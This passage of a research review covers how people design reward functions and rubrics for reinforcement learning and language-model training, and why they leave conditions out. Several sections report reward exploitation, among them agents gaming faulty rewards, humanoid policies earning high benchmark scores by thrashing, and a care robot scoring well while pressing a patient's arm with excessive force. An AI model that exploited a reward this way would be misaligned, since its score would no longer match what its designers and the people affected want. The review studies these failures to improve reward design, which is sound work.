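The test world had no lava, so the lava count is zero and neither exp(β w·φ) nor Z(w) depends on the weight of lava. A candidate reward that penalizes lava therefore fits the written reward exactly as well as an otherwise identical one that gives lava zero weight. The weight of grass does affect the fit, because Alice's reward affected how much grass the robot crossed.

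The robot then plans cautiously by drawing a sample of candidate rewards and assuming the worst of them at each step. If the sampled weights for lava run from −10 to +10, it treats lava as −10 and goes around. In the simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. The advantage remained when the designer had no lava detector and the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square, but it was smaller when the reward relied on a classifier that had been trained on dirt, grass and targets and sometimes labelled lava as a target.

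Caution makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. The method also can't recover a wish that none of the candidates can express. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the candidates need not take the same form as the written reward, so the robot can consider wishes that the designer had no way to write down. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to a designer who writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and treats each reward as independent evidence of the same wish.

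The first study used simulated designers. The researchers picked the written rewards at random or set them by hand, and left experiments with people for later. Results from people only partly fit the central assumption. The method could help the gridworld specialists whose rewards were valid only when food and water were close together, provided that the program was given the placements they had in mind. Rewards that failed even in those placements would produce misleading results. The method also assumes that designers' errors are haphazard, whereas most of those specialists tended to make the same error, ranking states.

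### Why authors leave conditions out

Reward designers may leave out a condition because they take it for granted. The contract analogy suggests this, as do the dog-training experiments by Ho and colleagues, in which people praised progress towards the house as if the learner already knew that the house mattered. But those participants were giving feedback, not writing a reward function, and nobody has shown that the same habit explains the gaps in published rewards.

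Reward designers may also miss a condition because nothing in training violates it. The lava simulations show what happens after such an omission, but not how often people make it, because the researchers built it in. Trial-and-error design gives a reason to expect such omissions. Knox and colleagues suspect that they found no catastrophic loopholes because the designers had already seen and removed them, but designers can't discover a missing condition this way if no test run violates it.

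The difficulty of measuring a condition has the most direct support, because Knox and colleagues tried to write three of the missing attributes themselves. For progress, they considered rewarding the share of the route covered. A car that always stops halfway then scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest, though they would much rather use the second. Breaking the law can lead to fines, time in court or time in prison, which are not measured in the same unit. Passengers' experience is also hard to measure, since a driver who brakes late but safely may frighten them, and surveys after every trip would be a nuisance. Knox and colleagues had more success with money as a common unit, since US agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the Department of Transportation's figure was $11.6 million per statistical life.

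Designers leave some conditions out deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises them to include only the attributes they need, because extra ones make the reward harder to tune, can pull the agent in conflicting directions and may obscure the main task. Designers also lack an agreed list of conditions to include. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorted the terms in driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and found that some of these lacked industry standards. Including a condition is not enough if the reward represents it too simply, and *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) argues that the safety terms in earlier rewards are too simple for real roads.

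Driving rewards fairly clearly leave out things that people care about, but the reasons are mostly conjecture. Knox and colleagues asked authors what their rewards contained and how they had designed them, but do not report asking why anything was missing. The best evidence that omission depends on the setting is that the lay participants usually specified too much when every relevant fact was on the screen. This is a reason to expect tools that ask designers about missing conditions could help.

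### When an omission does no harm

Many rewards leave things out and work well anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known cases of agents exploiting their rewards were benign and that designers could usually fix the reward. For rewards that depend only on outcomes, they argue that the danger comes from the agent's competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will fall over whatever its reward leaves out, but a very capable robot could rearrange the world to suit a faulty reward. Under the conditions of their model, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much like stopping at the balanced point in the recommender example.

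The harm from a misspecified reward also depends on how common extreme errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises theoretical results about a score that equals the true goal plus an error. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, selecting higher scores keeps finding better results. As extreme errors become more common, strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest scores come mostly from large errors. A condition the designer forgot can produce such errors if the agent can violate it severely and gain a lot by doing so.

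A condition that the reward omits may also hold by default. A language model that already answers politely before fine-tuning may stay polite under a rubric that doesn't mention politeness, as long as rude answers don't score higher. But if shorter answers score higher and politeness adds words, training can make the model less polite.

This makes it hard for a designer to know whether leaving out a condition is safe, because the answer can change while the reward stays the same, as Pan and colleagues found when they trained larger networks. She will notice the change only if she measures the condition separately.

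## Experiments with aids for reward designers

Watching designers shows which errors they make but seldom why. Experiments with aids give better evidence about causes, because if people stop making an error when given a certain kind of help, the lack of that help was probably part of the cause. This inference can be wrong, since the help may also make up for something else, such as too little time. Researchers have tried aids that compare whole behaviours, split the problem into smaller ones, or ask about conditions the designer neglected. Others have had a language model write the reward.

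### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Most of the RL specialists whom Booth and colleagues watched set their numbers by judging single states and did not compare the totals of whole runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, designed a measure that makes this comparison for them, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A person ranks some recorded runs from best to worst. A program then computes each run's return under the proposed reward and measures how well the two rankings agree. The measure is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

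coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. Like tau, the coefficient ranges from −1 to 1.

Their example is a self-driving car with four possible behaviours:

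| Behaviour | Return | Place under the reward | Place for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Drives safely 90% of the time, crashes 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stays parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crashes | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The second return is an average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50. Of the six pairs, five are in the same order and one is reversed, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If a crash gave −90 instead of −50, the risky driver would average 0 and tie with the parked car, and the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. Any heavier penalty would bring the coefficient to 1.

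The designer can use the coefficient without a true score or a training run. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that, for tasks that never end, the coefficient stays the same if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds potential-based shaping, as long as the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states.

However, the coefficient covers only the runs that the person ranked. Without the parked car in the example, the remaining three behaviours are in the right order and the coefficient is 1, although the reward still scores a car that crashes one time in ten above one that never moves. Muslimani and colleagues therefore advise ranking runs that differ a lot, and they made theirs by partly training agents on different rewards. For a set of rewards in Hungry Thirsty, the average correlation with coefficients from 1,200 runs was 0.83 for coefficients from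 12 runs and 0.93 for those from 25. All these runs had food and water in the same two neighbouring corners, so none included the long trip that had shown many of the specialists' rewards to be invalid.

### Choosing between two rewards

To test the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues recruited 11 people with research experience in reinforcement learning. The researchers told them that a domain expert had ranked 12 runs of Hungry Thirsty, though the researchers had ranked the runs themselves by the true score. Each participant chose between two rewards four times with no aid, four times with each reward's coefficient on the screen, and four times with the coefficients and a chart comparing the rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on average, across three learning algorithms and many settings, than agents trained on the other.

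Participants chose correctly 65% of the time without an aid, 93% with the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and the chart. Muslimani and colleagues report a 41% improvement with the coefficient, relative to the unaided rate, which is a gap of 28 percentage points. The same 11 people made a total of 44 choices in each condition. They rated the work as easier with an aid, at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.2 without one. They took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

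In 11 of the 12 reward pairs, the worse reward gave a positive number for being hungry but not thirsty, and the better one gave zero or less. For example, [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5] differ only in that entry, the second. Agents trained on the first reward ended with about 32 steps without hunger per episode, and agents trained on the second with about one. Nearly every choice therefore depended on whether an agent could earn reward by standing at the water, yet 55% of the participants did no better than chance without the coefficient. This fits what Booth and colleagues observed.

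The researchers computed the coefficient from the same score that decided which choice was correct, so a participant could do well by choosing the higher number. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the aid corrected anyone's reasoning. Three participants made no mistakes without the aid, and two liked the bare coefficient least of the three conditions because it gave them too little information.

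### Tuning eight weights for a landing

Choosing between finished rewards is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners with a master's degree or doctorate tuned a reward from scratch for Lunar Lander, a task in which a program lands a vehicle between two flags. The reward is a weighted sum of eight terms, and the standard weights differ so much in size that equal weights don't work.

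One researcher played the domain expert, watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs and adjusted the eight weights until they were satisfied. After each change, they could see the return of every clip under their current weights. Six of the eleven participants also saw the coefficient.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward with five random seeds and tested each reward on 125 landings. Agents trained on rewards from the group with the coefficient landed the vehicle on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. The group with the coefficient also made fewer adjustments on average (44, compared with 50) and reported about 30% less mental workload.

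This result depends on few people. The reported standard error of 0.20 is the largest possible for five participants with an average success rate of 0.20. It can occur only if one participant's reward landed the vehicle almost every time and the other four participants' rewards almost never did. A second participant with similar success would have doubled the group's average. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but its size is very uncertain.

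Since both groups saw the returns, the coefficient only summarized the 15 comparisons in one number. Most of the unaided group still failed, which suggests that seeing the returns is not enough when someone has to track 15 pairs and adjust eight weights at once. The participants never trained an agent while tuning, so a lucky training run could not mislead them.

No outside domain expert ranked anything in either experiment. The division of labour would still suit such an expert, because ranking video clips requires knowledge of the task but not of reinforcement learning. Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight terms covered everything the expert cared about, so their participants couldn't omit a condition. Because tuning remained slow, the researchers then trained reward models that automatically maximise a smooth version of the coefficient.

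### One environment at a time

A designer who writes one reward for several environments may fix it for one and break it for another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* reports experiments in which lay people could avoid this by writing a separate reward for each environment. A program then combined the rewards.

For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and the designer must set the penalty for crossing a patch of grass. In one garden, the robot should take a detour of 4 extra steps to avoid the grass, so any penalty above 4 works. In another, the detour takes 10 extra steps and the robot should cross, so any penalty below 10 works. A designer who considers each garden separately might choose 20 for the first and 1 for the second. Each number is wrong for the other garden, but together the two behaviours imply that the true penalty is between 4 and 10. The program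 makes this kind of inference with the same probability model as inverse reward design, and the robot plans with the average of the plausible rewards.

In the first experiment, 30 people on Mechanical Turk used sliders to set the weights of terrain types on a grid. In the second, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to keep its distance from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. They set weights for each environment separately and also chose a single set for all the environments together. The researchers showed everyone the route the robot should take and measured the results by *regret*, which is how much true reward the robot lost in new environments compared with the best possible route.

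Averaged over the two experiments, people took 51% less time when they wrote rewards for one environment at a time than when they wrote a reward for all environments together, and the robot had 70% less regret. People also found working on one environment at a time much easier. The rewards written for all environments together still did worse when the researchers applied the same kind of inference to them, so the benefit did not come only from the program's inference.

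In further experiments on the grid, each with 80 people, splitting the task helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. When every environment contained all five, people had to weigh all of them anyway, and when each contained only two, the problem was easy with or without splitting. Splitting saved time with five environments, but the savings were not statistically significant with three, seven or nine.

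These results suggest that part of the difficulty is handling several situations at once, and that people without any training can manage this if someone breaks up the problem for them. But the participants did not have to decide what the robot should do, and the researchers chose the environments. Any condition that never came up in those environments would still be missing from the reward function.

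### Questions about neglected conditions

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tried to find missing conditions by looking for signs of neglect. In their method, a robot infers the reward from a person's repeated demonstrations of a task. Suppose someone keeps a cup of coffee upright in every demonstration, but carries it past a laptop at 10 centimetres in one run and 60 in another. Either the distance to the laptop doesn't matter to her, or it does and she was too busy with the cup to control it.

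Merker and colleagues give each feature two numbers, its weight in the person's true reward and the attention she paid to it. If the attention is zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well. Analysis of the demonstrations then can't show whether she doesn't care about the feature or overlooked it, so somebody has to ask her.

The program measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Since some features naturally vary more than others, it compares the result with simulated demonstrations in which a policy either pursued that feature or ignored it. A language model rules out features that are probably irrelevant, so that the person isn't asked about them. The robot then names the features it is uncertain about in a fixed sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. Merker and colleagues report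 that people who taught a real robot arm gave more informative demonstrations after such an explanation than with no guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour.

This still requires the person to demonstrate the feature she had trouble controlling before. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows two possible movements and she picks the one she prefers. The program keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, treats the neglected ones as unknown, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then looks for the pair whose comparison would reduce its uncertainty most, usually one that differs in a neglected feature. The person also gets an explanation of which features to concentrate on.

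In simulation, starting from this corrected knowledge beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions. The simulated people attended only to the features named in the explanation, as the method assumes, so the simulation can't test that assumption. In a study with people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each made the inferred reward significantly more accurate, and using both helped more.

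The questions worked because people had preferences they hadn't conveyed, which supports the idea that omissions are partly failures of attention. But both methods begin with a list of candidate features. If "distance to the laptop" isn't on the list, the program never measures how much it varies or asks about it. Both methods also start from demonstrations or comparisons, and nobody in these experiments wrote a reward function.

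### From objectives to reward terms

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for non-experts to list the features of a reward function. The designer lists every objective she can think of, then keeps asking why each one matters until she reaches objectives that matter in themselves. For example, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimise time", and "drive safely" leads to "minimise collisions". Asking why can reveal objectives she hadn't listed. It also guards against rewarding a method instead of a result, since avoiding traffic is useful only if it saves time.

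The designer then finds a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds. An algorithm removes redundant measures using a diagram of what causes what. It counts a measure as covered if the reward includes it or if all its direct causes are covered, and it finds the minimum-cost set that covers every measure. This addresses the double counting that Knox and colleagues checked for in driving rewards.

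Finally, the person sets the weights by answering questions about hypothetical outcomes. With two terms, time and money, she might choose between arriving ten minutes later and paying five dollars more. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so each pair of positive weights corresponds to an angle between 0 and 90 degrees. If every question halves the remaining range, seven answers narrow it to less than one degree. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

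Shi and Knox prove that the answers can never contradict each other, because each question concerns a choice that the earlier answers left open. But if the person answers one question wrongly, the procedure discards her true weights, and no later answer can reveal the mistake. Shi and Knox don't discuss this disadvantage.

The choice of measures can also bring back the original problem. In one of Shi and Knox's tables, the measure for collisions is the car's peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). But hitting a cyclist may jolt the car no more than hard braking does. Shi and Knox suggest using several measures when the agent could exploit one of them. They have not tested the procedure on people, so it is unknown whether it would help non-experts list more conditions.

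### Language models that write rewards

A language model can write the entire reward function. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, prompted much of the later work. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellows programme, describes how it works. The language model reads the task description and the simulator's source code, then writes a batch of reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each one and keeps the reward whose policy scores best on the task. It then gives the model a summary of how each term of that reward changed during training, and the model writes new versions.

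This is the trial-and-error loop that Knox described, with a language model in place of the person who edits the reward. The model also writes many bad rewards. In one run where a robot arm had to press a button, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%. The system can discard the bad ones because it has a score that measures success, which a designer outside a benchmark may not have.

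The researchers implemented 14 published methods in one framework called BIRD. They ran six of them on 21 simulated robot tasks from four collections: Meta-World (a robot arm handling objects), MuJoCo (simple moving bodies), Assistax (robots that care for patients) and HumanoidBench. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and every method but one could train 40 policies per search. REvolve did best on three of the four collections, and no other method was consistently better than the rest.

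They also switched 30 design choices on and off one at a time, over nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four turns of its history
- judging each reward by the policy saved when its own return was highest
- giving the model summarised feedback
- using task success to compare rewards

Neither adding advice on reward engineering to the instructions nor including the simulator's source code made a clear difference. The researchers then tested 24 combinations of a few simple choices, which produced the two best-ranked methods in their comparison.

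Further results suggest that a strong language model avoids the crudest human errors. During the search, the researchers added a check that each reward scored an expert's demonstration higher than random behaviour, and it rejected none of about 600 candidates. But the tests do not show whether the rewards were overfit, because all the candidates for a task used the same learning algorithm and each had only one training run, so a candidate could have been selected because of a lucky run.

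The researchers let Eureka write 16 rewards for each of ten Meta-World tasks and varied how many it wrote per round. Revising the rewards over several rounds helped on three harder tasks, but on the other seven, writing all 16 at once did about as well.

### High scores and unnatural behaviour

To see whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies. They did not know which method had produced each clip. They rated how fully the robot had done the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour looked. The scores and ratings of completion in this table run from 0 to 1:

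| Collection | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average rating of completion | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The score and the raters agreed well on tasks where video can show success, such as moving an object with a robot arm. They agreed poorly on walking and crawling, and on patient care, where success depends on contact forces that the video doesn't show. In one care task, the robot got a good score for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

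On HumanoidBench, nine of the 67 policies reached at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots thrashed about instead of walking. However, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on HumanoidBench were the lowest possible, so any nine clips would be expected to get similar ratings. Most clips also had only one rater. Two behaviours that the researchers programmed by hand are more convincing evidence. A robot that hopped facing backwards and one that rocked in place got about as much of the benchmark's reward as the trained policies.

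The fault was in the benchmark's human-written reward, which most of the automated methods used to choose among their candidates. A more thorough search would exploit the fault more effectively. The researchers expect the gap between score and naturalness to widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective.

### Errors in the task description

Automation also shifts work to the task description. The researchers note that task descriptions usually state what the robot should achieve but leave out much of how, and they found some that were inaccurate. A designer who forgets to mention the lamp in a reward can forget it just as easily in a sentence to a language model. The model may supply some common-sense conditions itself, but DrEureka, a 2024 successor to Eureka for real robots, adds an instruction asking for stable, smooth motion, so in that case a person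 still had to think of the condition.

Some methods replace the benchmark score with a model that judges how well video frames of the trained policy match the description, so they depend on the judge's accuracy. The researchers' judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which they noticed only because people watched the clips. The judge's ratings also differed most from the benchmark scores for the best policies, where distinguishing good from very good matters most to the search.

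Language models can remove much of the coding and arithmetic from reward design, but a person still decides what counts as success. This may help domain experts, because a physician can check a sentence about a treatment more easily than a formula. In experiments by Rani and colleagues, lay people were also better at reading rewards than others were at writing them. The BIRD experiments can't show whether language models help domain experts, because each task had one fixed description. To find out, someone would have to give the same language model descriptions by domain experts and by RL specialists, and compare which conditions each group left out.

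## Studies of domain experts writing criteria for language models

Physicians, lawyers and teachers already write rubrics for language models, so researchers can see which conditions they include. Most of this research uses rubrics only to evaluate a model's answers. When a rubric is the reward in training, the model adapts to it, so an expert who writes a good rubric for evaluation may still write a poor reward. Fewer experiments test this.

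### What dietitians and teachers write

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared criteria written by domain experts, lay users and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five maths teachers, none of whom had written criteria for a language model before. The ten lay users had consulted a dietitian or nutritionist, or had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person worked through three requests to a chatbot, such as a question about a breakfast cereal or a student's half-finished algebra problem. Participants first read only the request and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read answers from three language models and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models did the same task.

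The experts wrote more specific criteria than the lay users or the language models. One dietitian required any recommended cereal to have less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10% of the daily values of fibre and protein. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A language model wrote a criterion requiring "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar, which leaves the grader to decide how much sugar is too much.

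The table gives the average number of criteria per author on four themes in nutrition, before and after reading the answers.

| Theme | Dietitians | Lay users | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Understandable answer | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
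| Visual formatting | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

Dietitians know that advice depends on a person's history and preferences, so before reading any answers they wrote criteria requiring the chatbot to ask about them. No lay user or language model did so at that point. But no dietitian wrote a criterion about whether the answer was easy to understand until they had seen some answers. The maths teachers also wrote nothing about formatting at first and then averaged 1.8 criteria on it, whereas lay users thought of it from the start.

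Experts and models sometimes wrote opposite criteria. A dietitian told the chatbot not to use the term "glycaemic index", while a model that had read the answers required an explanation of how refined grains affect it. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model required a breakdown of the steps that follow. Training a tutor on the model's criterion would reward the behaviour that the teacher wanted to remove.

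Each subject had only five authors of each kind, so the averages are rough. The models date from 2024 and had only minimal instructions, so newer ones might write more specific criteria. More importantly, nobody scored answers with the criteria, so the study shows what each group writes but not whose criteria work best.

### Criteria drift

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *criteria drift* for the way people change their criteria as they mark more outputs. The nine participants were developers who build products with language models, not domain experts. A model had extracted the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants marked its outputs as good or bad, and a tool called EvalGen chose automatic checks that agreed with their marks.

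Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns. At first they rejected any output that contained something else, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities were proper nouns. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks. Shankar and colleagues asked participants whether the final checks matched their marks, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 7.

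Participants discovered the criteria they needed for marking outputs as they marked them. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. This makes it hard to write a complete rubric in advance, but it doesn't show that later criteria are better. The two who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised that the strict version was unreasonable, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. In a study by Szymanski and colleagues, a dietitian read an answer that said straight away that a product was a poor choice, and she added a criterion requiring that. The criterion may be a good one, but she might not have thought it important if she had read different answers.

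Experts do not always revise their criteria much. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), researchers followed teaching specialists who wrote criteria for a chatbot. After using the chatbot, the specialists made no major structural changes to the criteria, perhaps because they had already worked on them over several sessions.

Seeing a few outputs can also mislead people. Shankar and colleagues summarise an experiment by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023) in which people new to writing prompts overgeneralised from single failures and threw out prompts that might have been good, even though the software let them test prompts systematically. Other research found that developers and academics also drew conclusions from too few outputs. Designers who judge a reward by one training run make a similar mistake.

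A rubric author can also generalise too little. In the study by Szymanski and colleagues, a dietitian had already forbidden ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, she added a criterion that forbade those two. An answer that recommended some other unsuitable diet would still pass. For the same request, a language model wrote that the answer should advise against harmful or unsustainable diets. That criterion covers all such diets, but only if the grader can recognise them. A rubric could include both the general rule and the expert's examples.

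### How far physicians agree on a criterion

Experts who have settled on a criterion may still disagree about whether an answer meets it. The largest dataset on this comes from HealthBench (Arora et al., 2025), a test containing 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, who gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. A language model marks the answers. To check its marking, physicians marked some answers themselves, and they agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

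Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks in which 186 physicians judged whether an answer met one of 34 shared criteria. Of the cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, 94% had exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of the marks were "met", two physicians marking at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35%, of cases. Agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

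Removing the marks of the seven physicians whose marking differed most lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually strict or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variation in marks to differences between physicians and 15.8% to differences between criteria. They treat the remaining 81.8% as case-specific noise, which overstates the disagreement, because that share also includes real differences in quality between answers. By a rough calculation, a disagreement rate of 22.5% accounts for about 62% of all the variation.

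Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or contained an ambiguous phrase, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself and 13.2% when there was none. An author can therefore reduce disagreement by choosing clearer cases, though the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation. The data cover how physicians apply a criterion, but not whether two of them would have written the same one.

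Agreement between physicians also depends on which model wrote the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians who each made 82,500 matching decisions on answers to Chinese medical cases. For the three language models with the most agreement, about 6% of cases scored below 0.6 on the study's measure, compared with 28% to 29% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Physicians who apply a rubric consistently to one model's answers may therefore apply it less consistently to another's, or to the same model's after training.

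Narrower criteria are easier to score. In *RubricsTree* (2026), researchers replaced broad principles for judging health advice with a tree of yes-or-no items and compared the automated scores with those of six medical experts. Agreement rose from 0.431 to 0.787 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers changed the whole scoring framework, so splitting the criteria may not account for all of the gain.

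Rubric writers can also test a rubric before relying on it. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians read three to five machine-written notes on the same consultation, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote a rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if, over repeated scorings, the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Like the trajectory coefficient that Muslimani and colleagues designed, this tests whether the rubric's total scores match the expert's ranking. But it uses only two notes per case, and a rubric could rank them correctly for a poor reason, such as length.

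### Expert rubrics against generated ones

Experts' time is expensive, so several teams have trained or prompted language models to write rubrics and used expert ones as the standard. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks that software agents perform, on scales from 1 to 5. Expert-designed rubrics scored 4.6 for relevance, 4.4 for lack of overlap and 4.5 for completeness, compared with 4.3, 4.2 and 4.1 for generated ones. Most of the gap came from unusual situations that experts had included and the generated rubrics sometimes left out, such as how the agent handles a CAPTCHA or a website's request limit.

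In medicine, *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics captured the general intent of human ones but not their detailed clinical criteria. *Rubricon* (2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.428 with human rubrics across four benchmarks, though this was higher than any method it was tested against. In research on the safety of software agents, *RUBAS* (2026) found that a human-revised set of rubrics was generally stricter than the models' versions, and suggests that revision mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or incomplete.

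Further training can make a model's rubrics less like an expert's. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared generated rubrics with expert ones on 542 prompts. A model that had learned from examples matched the expert criteria best. After further training with reinforcement learning, its rubrics often left out explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and added general qualities such as accuracy.

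These comparisons assume that the expert rubric is right. A generated rubric that differs from it could still train a better model, and the only way to find out is to train models with both.

### Training on expert rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, used the rubric to give each answer a single score out of ten. Training then made the answers with above-average scores more likely. The researchers tested the trained models on 1,000 other conversations, using the physicians' rubrics.

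| Reward used in training | Score on the held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

The test should have favoured the physicians' rubrics, because they came from the same project as the test rubrics. Yet model-written rubrics did about as well when the model writing them could see a reference answer. The 1.1-point gap between them means little, since what looks like the same method scored 37.2% elsewhere in the paper. Gunjal and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells human-written training data, so they had no obvious commercial reason to find that models can replace human authors.

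Without reference answers, model-written rubrics were about 3 points worse than the physicians'. Expert knowledge therefore seems to help, but an expert could perhaps supply it by writing or approving a good answer instead of a rubric. The judge also gave an overall mark, so a physician's badly chosen weights could do less damage than in a strict weighted sum.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) also found that generated rubrics, after refinement, trained a better model than expert ones. The expert rubrics gave different rewards to the answers to a prompt more often than any other method compared. A model needs these differences to learn, so a lack of them doesn't explain the result. The researchers suggest that it also matters whether the differences reflect real differences in quality.

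Gunjal and colleagues found that some refinements to model-written rubrics made little difference. The trained model scored 37.2% with or without criteria for mistakes to avoid, and 38.8% without the labels that ranked criteria by importance. They suggest that models are bad at anticipating mistakes. Inconsistent use of negative weights may also have contributed. In one of their medical examples, a criterion with a weight of −1 describes a bad answer, which "does not mention" a risk, but in a chemistry example, a criterion with the same weight describes a good answer, which "must not" make a false assumption. A program that applied the weights literally would penalize the good chemistry answer, though a judge that reads the whole rubric can probably infer the intended meaning.

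In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues tried to keep criteria up to date during training. Experts in physics, chemistry, biology and maths had written rubrics for 1,864 training questions, averaging 18 criteria each. At each step, another language model compared answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version. It turned differences that the rubric did not cover into new criteria, about eight per question, in an automated form of criteria drift.

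A chemistry example shows why new criteria might help. A rubric gives 9 points for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that also includes an irrelevant fact about acids gets the same score as one that also explains that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Experts mostly wrote down what a good answer contains, and irrelevant additions appeared only once the model was writing answers.

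Training on the extended rubrics produced better models than training on the fixed human ones, by up to 8% across several tests. These included held-out expert questions marked only on the experts' own criteria, so the added criteria improved performance on the original ones too. But a language model again did the marking, and neither Rezaei and colleagues nor Gunjal and colleagues had experts judge the trained models' answers directly.

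Rezaei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far missing criteria can push a training step in the wrong direction:

error in the step ≤ s × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Here s measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers change when its parameters change. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and that the written criteria have the right weights. It bounds the error in only one step, but training takes many steps, and small errors in the same direction can add up. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute left out of the written reward falls to its minimum in this way.

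### Why training is a harder test

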